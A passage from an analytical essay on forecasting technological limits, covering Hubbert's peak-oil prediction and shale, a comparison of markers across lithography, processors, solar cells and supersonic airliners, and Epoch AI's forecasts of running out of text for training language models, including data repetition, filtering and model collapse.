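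Alaskan oil, which began flowing through a new pipeline in 1977, helped output recover to a smaller peak in 1985. Output then fell to a low in 2008, according to the Department of Energy's *Crude Oil Production in the U.S.* It rose quickly after that and passed the 1970 record in 2018, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018, surpassing the previous record* (2019). The latest annual figure, from EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), is 42% above the 1970 level. If the count includes the liquids that come up with natural gas, output passed its old peak in 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019).

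Even before output recovered, it had fallen more slowly than the forecast implied. An S-curve with a total of 200 billion barrels, 6% early growth and a peak in 1970 gives about 1 billion barrels for 2008, but the United States produced 1.8 billion. Hubbert had partly anticipated this, writing that better extraction methods would probably slow the decline rather than postpone the peak.

### Oil from shale

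The oil in a conventional field has moved out of the rock where it formed and collected in porous rock, from which it flows readily into a well. A lot of oil never moved and remains in shale and other "tight" rock, whose pores connect so poorly that an ordinary vertical well collects very little.

To reach this oil, a company drills down to the layer, then turns the drill sideways and continues along it for a mile or more, which is called *horizontal drilling*. In the next step, *hydraulic fracturing*, it pumps in water, sand and chemicals at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open. Hubbert's paper did mention a trillion barrels in American "oil shale", but that is a different resource, a rock containing solid organic matter that yields oil only when heated.

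An American company first tried fracturing in 1947, nine years before Hubbert's forecast. From the late 1970s the Department of Energy funded research on extracting gas from shale, and in 1980 Congress created a tax credit for gas from unconventional sources. Mitchell Energy began drilling into the Barnett Shale in Texas in 1981, but did not find a cheap fracturing fluid that made the wells profitable until the late 1990s. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and combined its method with horizontal drilling. Other companies then adapted the combination for oil.

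They had a strong incentive, because the average price of American crude rose from about $26 a barrel in 2002 to nearly $100 in 2008. Price still affects how much shale oil is worth extracting. In March 2026 oil executives put the average break-even price in the two largest parts of the Permian Basin, the main shale region, at $63 and $69 a barrel. The market price averaged $65 in 2025.

In January 2026, EIA (2026) expected output to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. By October, after conflict in the Middle East had driven up prices, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) was forecasting 14.3 million for 2027, although the amount of oil in the rock had hardly changed.

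Shale wells also decline quickly, so producers have to keep drilling. Wells drilled during 2025 supplied about a quarter of that year's onshore output outside Alaska, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). A long period of low prices could therefore bring output down again well before the shale oil runs out.

### Was Hubbert right?

Hubbert's defenders judge the forecast by the oil it covered. *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy* takes this view and calls the forecasts "prescient". Hubbert's totals were for oil that existing techniques could extract, and he made them before Alaska became a state. Conventional output has never returned to its old peak. Total output in November 2017 was 10.07 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *U.S. production of crude oil grew 5% in 2017* (2018), and EIA estimates that 5.09 million came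 from tight rock. The remaining 4.98 million, which included Alaskan and deep-water oil, was about half the 1970 level.

The defenders can also point out that someone in 1962 who applied Hubbert's method to the Geological Survey's alternative estimate of 590 billion barrels would have had no reason to expect a peak in 1970.

Critics reply that the total was never fixed, because it depended on prices and methods. Hubbert acknowledged that producers were recovering only about a third of the oil underground. At that rate, 150 billion recoverable barrels implies about 450 billion in the ground, and recovering half of that would raise the total to 225 billion without any new discoveries. The Geological Survey's estimate of 590 billion was just as sensitive to the recovery rate. It assumed 50% recovery, but Vincent McKelvey, later the Survey's director, thought 75 to 85% more likely, which would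 raise the estimate to between 885 billion and a trillion.

Deming reports that the United States had produced 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021, well above both of Hubbert's totals. Adding the annual figures in EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition* brings this to about 253 billion by the end of 2024.

Deming's article is openly polemical, and its pages on Hubbert's politics in the 1930s have little bearing on whether the forecast was sound. But it makes a good objection based on Hubbert's own examples. Oil production in Illinois had peaked around 1910 and declined for decades. Then geologists began using seismographs to find fields hidden beneath glacial debris, and output reached a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert described this history and even expected a third cycle in Illinois, but still drew a single peak for the whole country. His example of a simple rise and fall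 was Ohio, where output had declined since 1896, but by 2019 Ohio had also passed its old record.

I think Hubbert's defenders are right about the date of the peak and his critics are right about total recoverable oil. Calling shale "unconventional" could be a way to protect the forecast from any new method, but Hubbert did state in 1956 that his forecast assumed existing techniques. He also argued that improvements in recovery over the next 10 or 15 years were unlikely to significantly affect the peak. For the date to be right, the total had to stay roughly fixed only for that long. That assumption was much less safe for the following half-century.

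The correct prediction of the date, which made Hubbert famous, came from the higher of two estimates of total production, included in case the main estimate was too low. The main estimate, 150 billion barrels, put the peak in about 1965, when output was still rising.

### Gas, world oil and the length of the decline

Hubbert used the same method for American natural gas. Assuming a total of 850 trillion cubic feet, he predicted that annual output would peak at about 14 trillion around 1970. Output reached a temporary peak in 1973, so his date was again close, but he badly underestimated the height. Output was about 22 trillion that year, and EIA gives a record of 39 trillion for 2025.

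Hubbert's forecast for world oil was also wrong about the date. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and put the peak at about 2000. According to Deming, world output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018. Estimates of the total were still changing while Hubbert prepared the forecast. Weeks had estimated 155 billion barrels for the Middle East only a few years earlier. After new discoveries, Hubbert raised this to 375 billion, which he called a rough order of magnitude. The United States was much better explored, and Hubbert forecast its peak only 9 to 14 years ahead, compared with 44 for the world.

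Annual American oil production took 48 years to pass its 1970 record, and the limit had serious effects before shale removed it. To meet demand, the United States roughly doubled its oil imports, from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day, by 1973. That October, Arab producers stopped exports to the United States because of its support for Israel. Oil prices quadrupled, and drivers queued for petrol.

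## How well four markers separate the limits that fell from those that held

For each predicted limit in the four histories, the table shows what a well-informed person could have said about each marker at the time. A history has more than one row when the outcome depends on which quantity is considered.

| Predicted limit | Outcome | Method or function? | Pathways in view | Incentive | Deciding assumption |
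|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977: optical lithography stops at about 1.44 µm | Fell | Method | Several | Strong | How wide a lens factories can use (practice) |
| 2001: optical lithography cannot print a 45 nm half pitch | Fell | Method | Several | Strong | Air under the lens (practice) |
| 2003: immersion stops at about 36 nm | Held for one exposure, then bypassed | Method | Several | Strong | Wave nature of light (physics) |
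| 1995: leakage becomes a problem from 2004, which limits clock frequency | Held | Method | Few | Strong | Thermal voltage (physics) and cooling budget (practice) |
| The same, for work that divides among cores | Bypassed | Method | Several | Strong | One core does all the work (practice) |
| The same, for serial work | Partly bypassed, with slower growth | Method | Few | Strong | As for clock frequency |
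| About 1960: American steam plants stall near 40% efficiency (no dated forecast) | Held for decades, then bypassed | Method | One good one | Weak until 1973 | Affordable steel and cheap fuel (practice) |
| 1824: Carnot's bound on heat engines | Held | Function | None | Strong | Second law of thermodynamics (physics) |
| 1961: single-junction solar cells stop at about 30% | Held, then bypassed | Method | Stacked cells | Weak | Light absorption and emission with one band gap (physics) |
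| 1956: American oil output peaks by about 1970 | Held until 2018, then fell | Method | Few cheap ones | Weak at 1956 prices | Existing extraction techniques (practice) |

### Method or function

Carnot's bound is the only limit in the table that applies to a function, turning heat into work, and it has held for two centuries. The others apply to methods, and in most of those cases people eventually got more of what they wanted. But this marker does not predict whether the limit on a method will itself hold. The 1977 lithography limit fell within a few years, while the clock limit still largely stands, and both concerned methods.

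A forecaster can apply this marker before anyone finds a way around the limit. One way is to try restating the argument for the limit without mentioning any device. Carnot's argument can be restated this way because it relies only on two temperatures and the second law of thermodynamics. The 1977 forecast can't, because it assumes a lens, and neither can the solar limit, which assumes a cell with a single band gap.

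It is much harder to know whether another method will arrive in time. Most of the eventual bypasses, including fracturing, combined-cycle plants and multicore chips, already existed in some form when the limit began to matter. The engineer E. D. Jackson also proposed stacked solar cells in 1955, six years before Shockley and Queisser published their limit. But the delay before they took effect varied widely. Multicore chips reached desktop computers about 16 years after an Intel manager described one, while American oil output passed its old record 71 years after the first fracturing trial.

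The technologies that failed also had early versions. In 1977 X-ray lithography looked at least as promising as a better lens, and superconducting computers have been a possible successor to silicon for decades. Knowing that a limit applies only to one method is a good reason not to write off the function, but it isn't enough to predict when another method might achieve it.

### Counting or weighing pathways

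Engineers could shrink the features printed by optical lithography by improving the wavelength, the numerical aperture (NA) of the lens and the process constant k₁. These improvements multiply. The smallest feature shrank from about 2,610 nm on the machines of 1977 to 44 nm on immersion machines using 193 nm light with a k₁ of 0.31, a factor of 59.

| Variable | 1977 | Immersion | Improvement | Share of the total (log scale) |
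|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 436 nm | 193 nm | 2.3 times | 20% |
| NA | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1 times | 51% |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.31 | 3.2 times | 29% |

Shorter wavelengths provided only a fifth of the improvement, though the experts in 1977 expected progress to come from them. Half came from the lens, which they thought had little room left to improve. A forecaster who counted the three possible pathways would have done better than one who tried to pick the best.

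Serial computing had fewer pathways. A single core's speed is its clock frequency multiplied by the work it does per tick. When clock frequency stalled, designers could still increase the work per tick, but this took more transistors and power for diminishing gains. Both pathways also produced heat, so pursuing one left less cooling capacity for the other. Markov also describes a conjecture, P ≠ NC, that some problems one processor can solve efficiently have no efficient parallel solution. It was unproven when Markov wrote. If it is true, extra cores can never fully replace a faster one.

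A simple count of alternatives can also mislead in the other direction. Steam plants had one good alternative, the gas turbine, and it was enough. Lithographers around 2000 had several possible successors to optical printing, but only extreme ultraviolet reached mass production, and it did so years late.

Competition between pathways may even slow each one down. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer displays and car batteries. When more technologies competed in a market, each one improved in smaller steps, with longer waits between them. The statistical evidence was much stronger for the longer waits than for the smaller steps. This fits the idea that competing technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers.

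That result counts against treating five pathways as five independent chances, each with the industry's full resources behind it. It does not refute Gwern's argument that a technology with many pathways needs only one to succeed, because the study measured the progress of each technology, while a buyer cares about the best one available. The causation might also be reversed, since a market may attract many rivals because no existing product is good enough.

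Forecasters should weigh pathways as well as count them. A pathway deserves more weight if it already works at some scale, could bring a large gain, and does not depend on the same scarce resource as the others. It also helps if companies can adopt it without replacing everything else, which was much easier with immersion than with X-rays.

People can weigh competing technologies carefully and still pick the wrong one. Sood and colleagues report that General Motors spent more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells for cars before lithium-ion batteries overtook them.

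### Incentive and the speed of airliners

Airliner speed is a test of incentives from outside the four histories. In the 1940s, many people feared that aircraft could not safely pass the speed of sound, because drag rises steeply near it and controls can stop working properly. Chuck Yeager broke this "sound barrier" in the rocket-powered Bell X-1 on 14 October 1947. Military jets soon did so routinely, and in the 1960s American officials expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990.

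Concorde, an Anglo-French airliner, carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound (Mach 2). It entered service in 1976 and cut the flight between London and New York from about seven hours to three and a half. Airlines ended up flying 14 of them. A Soviet rival carried passengers for less than a year. There has been no supersonic passenger service since Concorde retired in 2003, and ordinary airliners still cruise at around 900 km/h, about as fast as the first successful jets in the late 1950s.

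Physics made the extra speed expensive. In level flight an aircraft needs this much thrust:

thrust = weight / (lift-to-drag ratio)

Supersonic aircraft create shock waves, which add drag. Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was about 7, compared with about 17 for a Boeing 747 at its normal cruising speed, so Concorde needed about 2.4 times as much thrust per tonne. Its narrow body also had few seats, which raised its fuel use per passenger. The tanks held about 95 tonnes of fuel, nearly a tonne per passenger, and Concorde burned three to four times as much fuel per passenger as a full 747.

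In 1997 a return Concorde ticket between New York and London cost about $8,000, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. Someone who would otherwise have bought the cheapest ticket paid over $1,000 for each hour saved. The extra cost was far smaller for people who already flew first class, so Concorde had a market, but a tiny one.

Noise was the other obstacle. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people on the ground hear as a *sonic boom*. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the United States, except with special permission. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to protect people from booms and had no objection to speed itself. It banned supersonic speed because researchers could not say how much boom was acceptable and the technology for monitoring and controlling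 booms was limited.

In that document, the FAA proposes to replace the ban with a limit on the boom. Aircraft could fly at any speed if the pressure change at the ground stayed within 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was around 2 pounds per square foot.

Some flights could meet the new limit because sound travels more slowly in cold air, at about 295 metres per second at cruising altitude and 340 near the ground. An aircraft flying at 330 metres per second at cruising altitude is supersonic, but its shock waves bend upwards as they enter the warmer air below and may never reach the ground. In still air this works up to about Mach 1.15 (340/295), which is much slower than Concorde.

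According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the ban was still in force on 25 August 2026, eight days after the deadline for comments on the proposal. A related bill, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, was still before Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. A presidential order requires the FAA to set final noise standards by June 2027.

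The effects of the ban on supersonic flight over land are hard to separate from those of cost. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which left fewer flights to pay for developing the aircraft. But airlines could still fly supersonic over the oceans, where the time savings are largest, and they bought very few Concordes. Cost was probably enough to keep most airliners subsonic. Ending the ban would not settle whether it still is. The FAA says it cannot estimate what it would cost operators to keep booms quiet, but it assumes manufacturers will find affordable ways to do so.

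Airliner speed shows that a limit can survive long after engineers have learned how to pass it if the incentive to do so is weak. Buyers had paid for faster processors every year, so Intel had a strong incentive to keep raising clock frequency. That limit held anyway, because the incentive did not change how leakage depends on voltage. A weak incentive is therefore a good reason to expect a limit to stand, but a strong one does not mean that it will fall.

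Incentives can also change after the forecast. Higher prices made shale oil worth extracting, and competition from a new technology can prompt improvements in an old one. Henderson cites work by Utterback and Kim on household iceboxes, which improved dramatically once electric refrigerators threatened to replace them. Gas lighting improved so much that it "nearly bankrupted the fledgling Edison Electric Company". In such cases the old technology may seem to have reached its limit only because nobody has needed to improve it.

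### Physical assumptions and current practice

The fourth marker, the assumptions behind a limit, best separates the limits in the table that fell from those that held. Where physics set the deciding number, as with Carnot's bound, the solar limit and the thermal voltage, the method stopped close to the theoretical limit. Where the number described current practice, the limit either fell or lasted only until someone found it worthwhile to change the practice. That could still take a long time. American steam plants stayed at about 40% efficiency for half a century though no law of physics kept them there, and the ban on supersonic flight has outlasted the 1973 state of knowledge that justified it.

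The two kinds of assumption can be hard to tell apart, as with the 1977 ceiling on lens width. A useful check is to ask what would change each number in the calculation. The lens ceiling would change if factory managers accepted a smaller margin of error, whereas the thermal voltage would change only if the chip got colder.

A forecast can also be right for the wrong reasons. The 2003 estimate that immersion lithography would stop at about 36 nm used the wrong values for wavelength, k₁ and NA, but the errors nearly cancelled, so the estimate deserves less credit than the lower bound on k₁.

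Forecasts err in both directions because forecasters leave out the conditions their predictions depend on. Pessimists tend to assume that current practice will continue, while optimists tend to assume that someone will solve the problems in the way. Markov's examples of optimism include a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that predicted machines with 50 physical qubits, the basic units of quantum information, by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit machine in 2017. Markov attributes such errors to overlooking important limits and to relying on solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them.

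A history of failed pessimistic forecasts is therefore weak evidence against a new one. By 2001, lithographers had good reason to distrust predictions that lithography was near its limit, but a processor designer who was equally confident about clock speeds would have expected 10 GHz chips, which never arrived.

### The dispute over predicting limits

Scholars of technology disagree about whether anyone can identify a method's limit in advance. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), the consultant Richard Foster argued that managers can. He argued that a technology's performance, plotted against the effort spent on it, follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as the technology nears its physical limit. He advised managers to estimate that limit and move to a new technology before the old one reaches it. One of his examples is the sailing ship,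 which cannot go faster than the efficiency of its sails allows, however refined the design.

The historian Edward Constant gave a more detailed example in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He used the term "presumptive anomaly" for a case in which science indicates that a currently successful technology will fail under future conditions. Propeller aircraft were still getting faster in the 1930s, but some engineers could already see that these aircraft would perform poorly near the speed of sound.

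The problem comes from the tips of the propeller, which move forward with the aircraft while also going round:

tip speed = √(V² + (π × D × n)²)

A propeller's tips move forward with the aircraft as they rotate, so they travel faster as the aircraft speeds up. If a propeller 3.4 metres across turns 1,400 times a minute, the rotation alone moves its tips at about 249 metres per second. At an aircraft speed of 100 metres per second (360 km/h), the tips travel at 268 metres per second, which is below the speed of sound. At 200 metres per second (720 km/h), they reach 319 metres per second, which is faster than sound in the cold air at high altitude. Shock waves then form on the blades and waste much of the engine's power.

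Designers could delay this only slightly with thinner blades and slower rotation. The speed record for piston-engined aircraft is still about 850 km/h, which jets passed in the 1940s. The engineers had identified a real limit in advance.

Henderson replies that such reasoning is easier in hindsight, since the lithography experts of 1977 also started from sound physics. Henderson concludes that the idea of a technological life cycle is better for predicting where companies will invest than where a technology will stop improving.

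Clayton Christensen's *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) gives further evidence for this from the disk-drive industry. Disk drives read and write data with magnetic heads. Manufacturers were replacing heads made of ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, with thin-film heads, but they disagreed about when ferrite had reached its limit. IBM switched early, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept improving ferrite heads and stored data far more densely than IBM had with the same technology. If the physics of ferrite had set the limit that IBM saw, its rivals should have stopped at about the same density. Christensen suggests that a technology may stop improving because a company expects it to mature and moves its engineers to other work.

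Both sides are right about their own cases, because the limits had different causes. The propeller limit depended on the speed of sound, which no supplier could change, while the limits that Henderson and Christensen studied depended on the skill of particular companies. People can use physics to identify a limit in advance when a physical constant stops further progress, and they can check at the time whether one does.

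The jet engine also shows how experts can be right about an old method and wrong about its replacement. A German jet flew in August 1939, but in June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged gas turbines too heavy to be practical in aircraft.

### Whether a plateau is a warning

Foster argued that slowing progress is a sign that a limit is near. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on 14 technologies from four markets. Most improved in sharp steps separated by long periods without improvement, rather than along a single S-curve. A new technology could overtake an old one, fall behind again or never overtake it. Liquid-crystal displays, for example, passed the resolution of cathode-ray tubes in 1996, lost the lead for a few years and regained it for good in 2001.

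Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model in 2012. The model predicts when a technology will next improve and by how much. They held back the last five years of data for each technology and compared the model's predictions with those of exponential growth, several S-curves and other methods. Their model had the lowest median error and was the most accurate, or tied for most accurate, on 10 of the 25 technologies.

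The much cruder method of assuming that a technology would not improve at all for five years did surprisingly well. When none of the methods used extra information about the market, its median error was 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for the standard S-curves and 0.45 for exponential growth. In the model, the waits between improvements averaged about 20 years for incandescent lamps and 15 months for magnetic storage.

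Five years without progress are therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit, because such pauses may be typical of that technology. It makes more sense to compare a pause with earlier ones in the same technology. That comparison would have made the stall in processor clock speeds after 2004 look serious, since speeds had been doubling about every two years.

These studies don't fully refute Foster. His curves plot performance against effort, while Sood and colleagues plotted it against time and had no data on research spending. A technology that stops improving because nobody is working on it could still follow an S-curve when plotted against effort. Sood and colleagues also counted only products on sale, so steady progress in a laboratory would appear as a flat line followed by a jump.

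### Hindsight, famous cases and small numbers

Anyone who fills in the table at the start of this section already knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to label the lens ceiling "practice" and the thermal voltage "physics". Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained the end of optical lithography as a predictable result of the resolution formula. The formula would then have been an example of physics revealing a limit.

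Loose definitions make the problem of hindsight worse. Sood and colleagues note that people quote Moore's law with doubling times of both 12 and 18 months. Over ten years, the first gives an improvement of about 1,000 times and the second about 100 times, so a supporter of the law can often find a version that fits the data. The terms "method", "strong incentive" and "several pathways" leave at least as much room for choice.

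The cases are also famous, remembered because their outcomes were surprising or costly. The steam plateau is in the table because efficiency stalled, though nobody is known to have predicted the date of the stall. Constant's jet engine example has a similar problem, because historians write fewer books about technologies that turned out to be fine despite scientific arguments for abandoning them.

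The table's ten rows come from only four histories, and rows from the same history are not independent. A worthless marker that sorted cases by coin toss would still sort four independent cases correctly one time in 16. With four such markers, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. If someone tried ten and reported the best, the chance would be about 48%.

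A fair test would start from a list compiled before the outcomes were known. The semiconductor roadmaps would be a good source because they marked in red the future requirements with no known manufacturable solution. Researchers could take every red entry from several editions and decide in advance what would count as falling or holding, and by what date. People who did not know the outcomes would then score the markers, using only documents from before each forecast. Researchers would need about 30 independent cases to distinguish a marker that is right three times in four from a coin toss. Many of these cases would have to come from other industries, since chipmaking problems tend to share causes. The sample would also need to include stalls that nobody predicted, to show how often forecasters miss a limit.

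Until someone does this, the markers are more useful for finding the weak point in a claim than for estimating its probability. The cases of Carnot's bound and the propeller don't depend on the statistics, because anyone can check the physics. The evidence on incentives and pathways is much weaker.

### Questions to ask about a claimed limit

The order matters because an early answer can make some of the later questions unnecessary.

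1. What quantity is supposed to stop improving, at what value and by what date? Without these, no outcome could show that the claim was wrong.
2. Which number in the argument decides the result, and what would have to happen for that number to change?
3. Does the argument still work without mentioning the current method? If it does, the limit applies to the function, and looking for another method will not help.
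4. Which alternatives already work at some scale, how much could each one add, and do they depend on the same scarce resource?
5. What would the next improvement cost, and who would gain enough from it to pay?
6. If progress has already slowed, how does the pause compare with earlier ones, and did people keep investing during it?

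## The claimed shortage of training data for AI

Human-written text is a finite stock, like oil. The best-known forecast that it will run out comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The first version failed within two years, mainly because Epoch had counted too little text as usable.

### Epoch AI's two forecasts

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text in existence. It predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and lower-quality text, such as most social media posts, between 2030 and 2050.

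"High-quality" meant text that had passed some test of usefulness, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and web pages that readers had recommended. The forecasters estimated the amount of text in digitised books, papers and public code, and assumed that these made up 30 to 50% of an ideal training set. This gave a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens, growing 4 to 5% a year. The largest training set at the time had about 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing by more than 50% a year.

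The forecasters projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of training sets. The other started from training compute, C. Training takes about 6 operations for each token and each *parameter* (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the best use of a given amount of compute was then thought to be about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens should therefore have D/20 parameters, which makes C equal to 6 × D × D/20. Solving for D gives

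D = √(20 × C / 6)

A hundred times more compute therefore calls for only ten times more text.

In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which was already more than the estimated stock of high-quality text.

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) raised their estimate of the stock of usable public text from about 10 trillion tokens to about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave two main reasons. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, and the web is much larger, so the estimate rose fivefold. Developers had also learned that they could train on the same text several times, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. They now expected a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely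 in 2028.

Neither version predicted that AI progress would stop. *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), the forecasters' summary of the first version, gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. That estimate was based on a poll of colleagues. In the 2024 paper, the forecasters expected developers to find ways around the shortage.

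Later accounts often leave this out. In August 2026 the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 was still warning that high-quality text might run out that year, a date the forecasters had dropped in 2024. Data Stewards points out that the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, mentions the range of 2026 to 2032. These accounts repeat one estimate, so they add no independent support. Epoch AI does not appear to have revised it since 2024.

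The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their training sets, so it is hard to check how much of the stock developers have used. In 2025, Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, including images and video. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. It trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion, according to *The Big Picture*, a technical blog post. DeepSeek's training sets therefore grew a little more than twofold in about a year and a half, more slowly than the 2.4-fold annual growth in the 2024 forecast.

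### Data as fossil fuel

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the idea of a data limit famous in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, said that the field had reached "peak data", and concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end.

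The talk named no quantity or date, so nobody can score it as a forecast. The comparison with fossil fuel is also only partly right. Burning oil destroys it, and oil output falls after its peak, but a developer who has used all the available text can train the next model on it again. The shortage is of new text for training sets that keep growing. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's forecasters, compared the situation to a gold rush when speaking to Fortune (2024). That comparison is slightly closer, because using gold doesn't destroy it.

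### How much time a larger stock buys

The comparison with oil works better for the arithmetic. If developers multiply their use of text by g each year, a stock k times larger lasts this much longer:

extra years = ln k / ln g

| Growth in use each year | Stock four times larger | Stock ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 years | 5.7 years |
| 2.4 times | 1.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.7 times | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |

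The middle rate is from the 2024 forecast, and the highest is a more recent figure from Epoch AI. The first row shows what would happen if growth slowed.

If the number of tokens used in training grows 2.4-fold a year, it takes only 2.6 years to go from the bottom of the forecasters' 90% interval, 100 trillion tokens, to the top, 1,000 trillion. A developer who used 33 trillion tokens in 2026 would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years at that rate, and in more than five years at 1.5-fold annual growth.

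A method that enlarges the stock of training data once, even tenfold, postpones the shortage by a few years. To remove the shortage, a method has to keep producing useful training data as demand grows.

### Repeating the same text

One pass through a training set is called an *epoch*. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. Up to four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of new text, a result that *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still treats as the standard reference. They fitted this formula:

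effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Training for four epochs (R = 3) is worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen epochs are worth about 10.6 times as much, and the limit with endless repetition is about 16 times. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already includes an allowance for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the gain from repetition twice.

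Later work suggests that the constant depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on compute. In ordinary training, the model eventually *overfits*, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. They suppressed this by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the combination could match the standard method with about a fifth of the text.

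Another approach is to train a *diffusion language model*, which learns to fill in words hidden at random places in a passage, whereas an ordinary model always predicts the next token. Each epoch hides different words, so the same passage gives the model a new exercise. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues found that repeated text stayed almost as useful as new text for about 100 epochs. Diffusion models need considerably more compute than ordinary models to reach the same loss, so they are a poor choice while text is plentiful.

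Both results come from small experiments. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock, and nobody has published a test of either method on a model close in size to the largest ones.

### Choosing better text

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, measured how much progress had come from better text and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe had the same effect as only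 a 3.7-fold increase.

This result is weaker evidence for selection as a pathway than it looks, because the gain is in compute. The best amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a 12-fold saving in compute corresponds to only about a 3.5-fold saving in text. The experiment was also tiny. The largest training run with a published estimate, for the model Grok 4, used 50 million times as much compute, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Patel and Han themselves warn that small models benefit unusually from clean text because they have little capacity to spare, and that many improvements to models matter only at large scale. Most of the newer collections are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get.

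Some evidence suggests that large models need less filtering of their training data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with training on five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept only 2.1% of the text. The smallest models did worst on the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it after enough passes through the data. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can keep poor text from interfering with what it learns from good text, while still learning from the poor text which words tend to occur together.

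If this holds at full size, the amount of usable data depends on compute, much as the amount of recoverable oil depends on price. The archive they sampled contains 240 trillion tokens, and one widely used strict filter reduces it to 3.8 trillion. But they estimate that training on the whole unfiltered archive would beat using a standard filter only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and ten times the forecast they cite for 2030.

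Developers can get more training text by loosening their quality filters without removing them. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that when the best text is scarce, adding somewhat worse text works better than repeating the best. In equal amounts, the cleaner text still works better.

### Text written by models

Language models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, more text than Meta used to train Llama 3. The question is whether a model can learn anything from such *synthetic* text that was not in the human text used to train the model that wrote it.

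Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that training each model on the output of the last leads to *model collapse*, in which rare material disappears and the output becomes increasingly uniform. In a simple example, someone measures 100 people's heights, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 new heights from that curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. Because a sample tends to miss the extremes, the fitted variance shrinks by an average of 1% each round. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰), and very tall and very short people have almost vanished.

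Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this depends on throwing the old data away. They analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation learns from data that the previous generation produced. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the original. If new data join the old, the error after many generations is at most

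1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original. Their experiments with small language models followed the same pattern.

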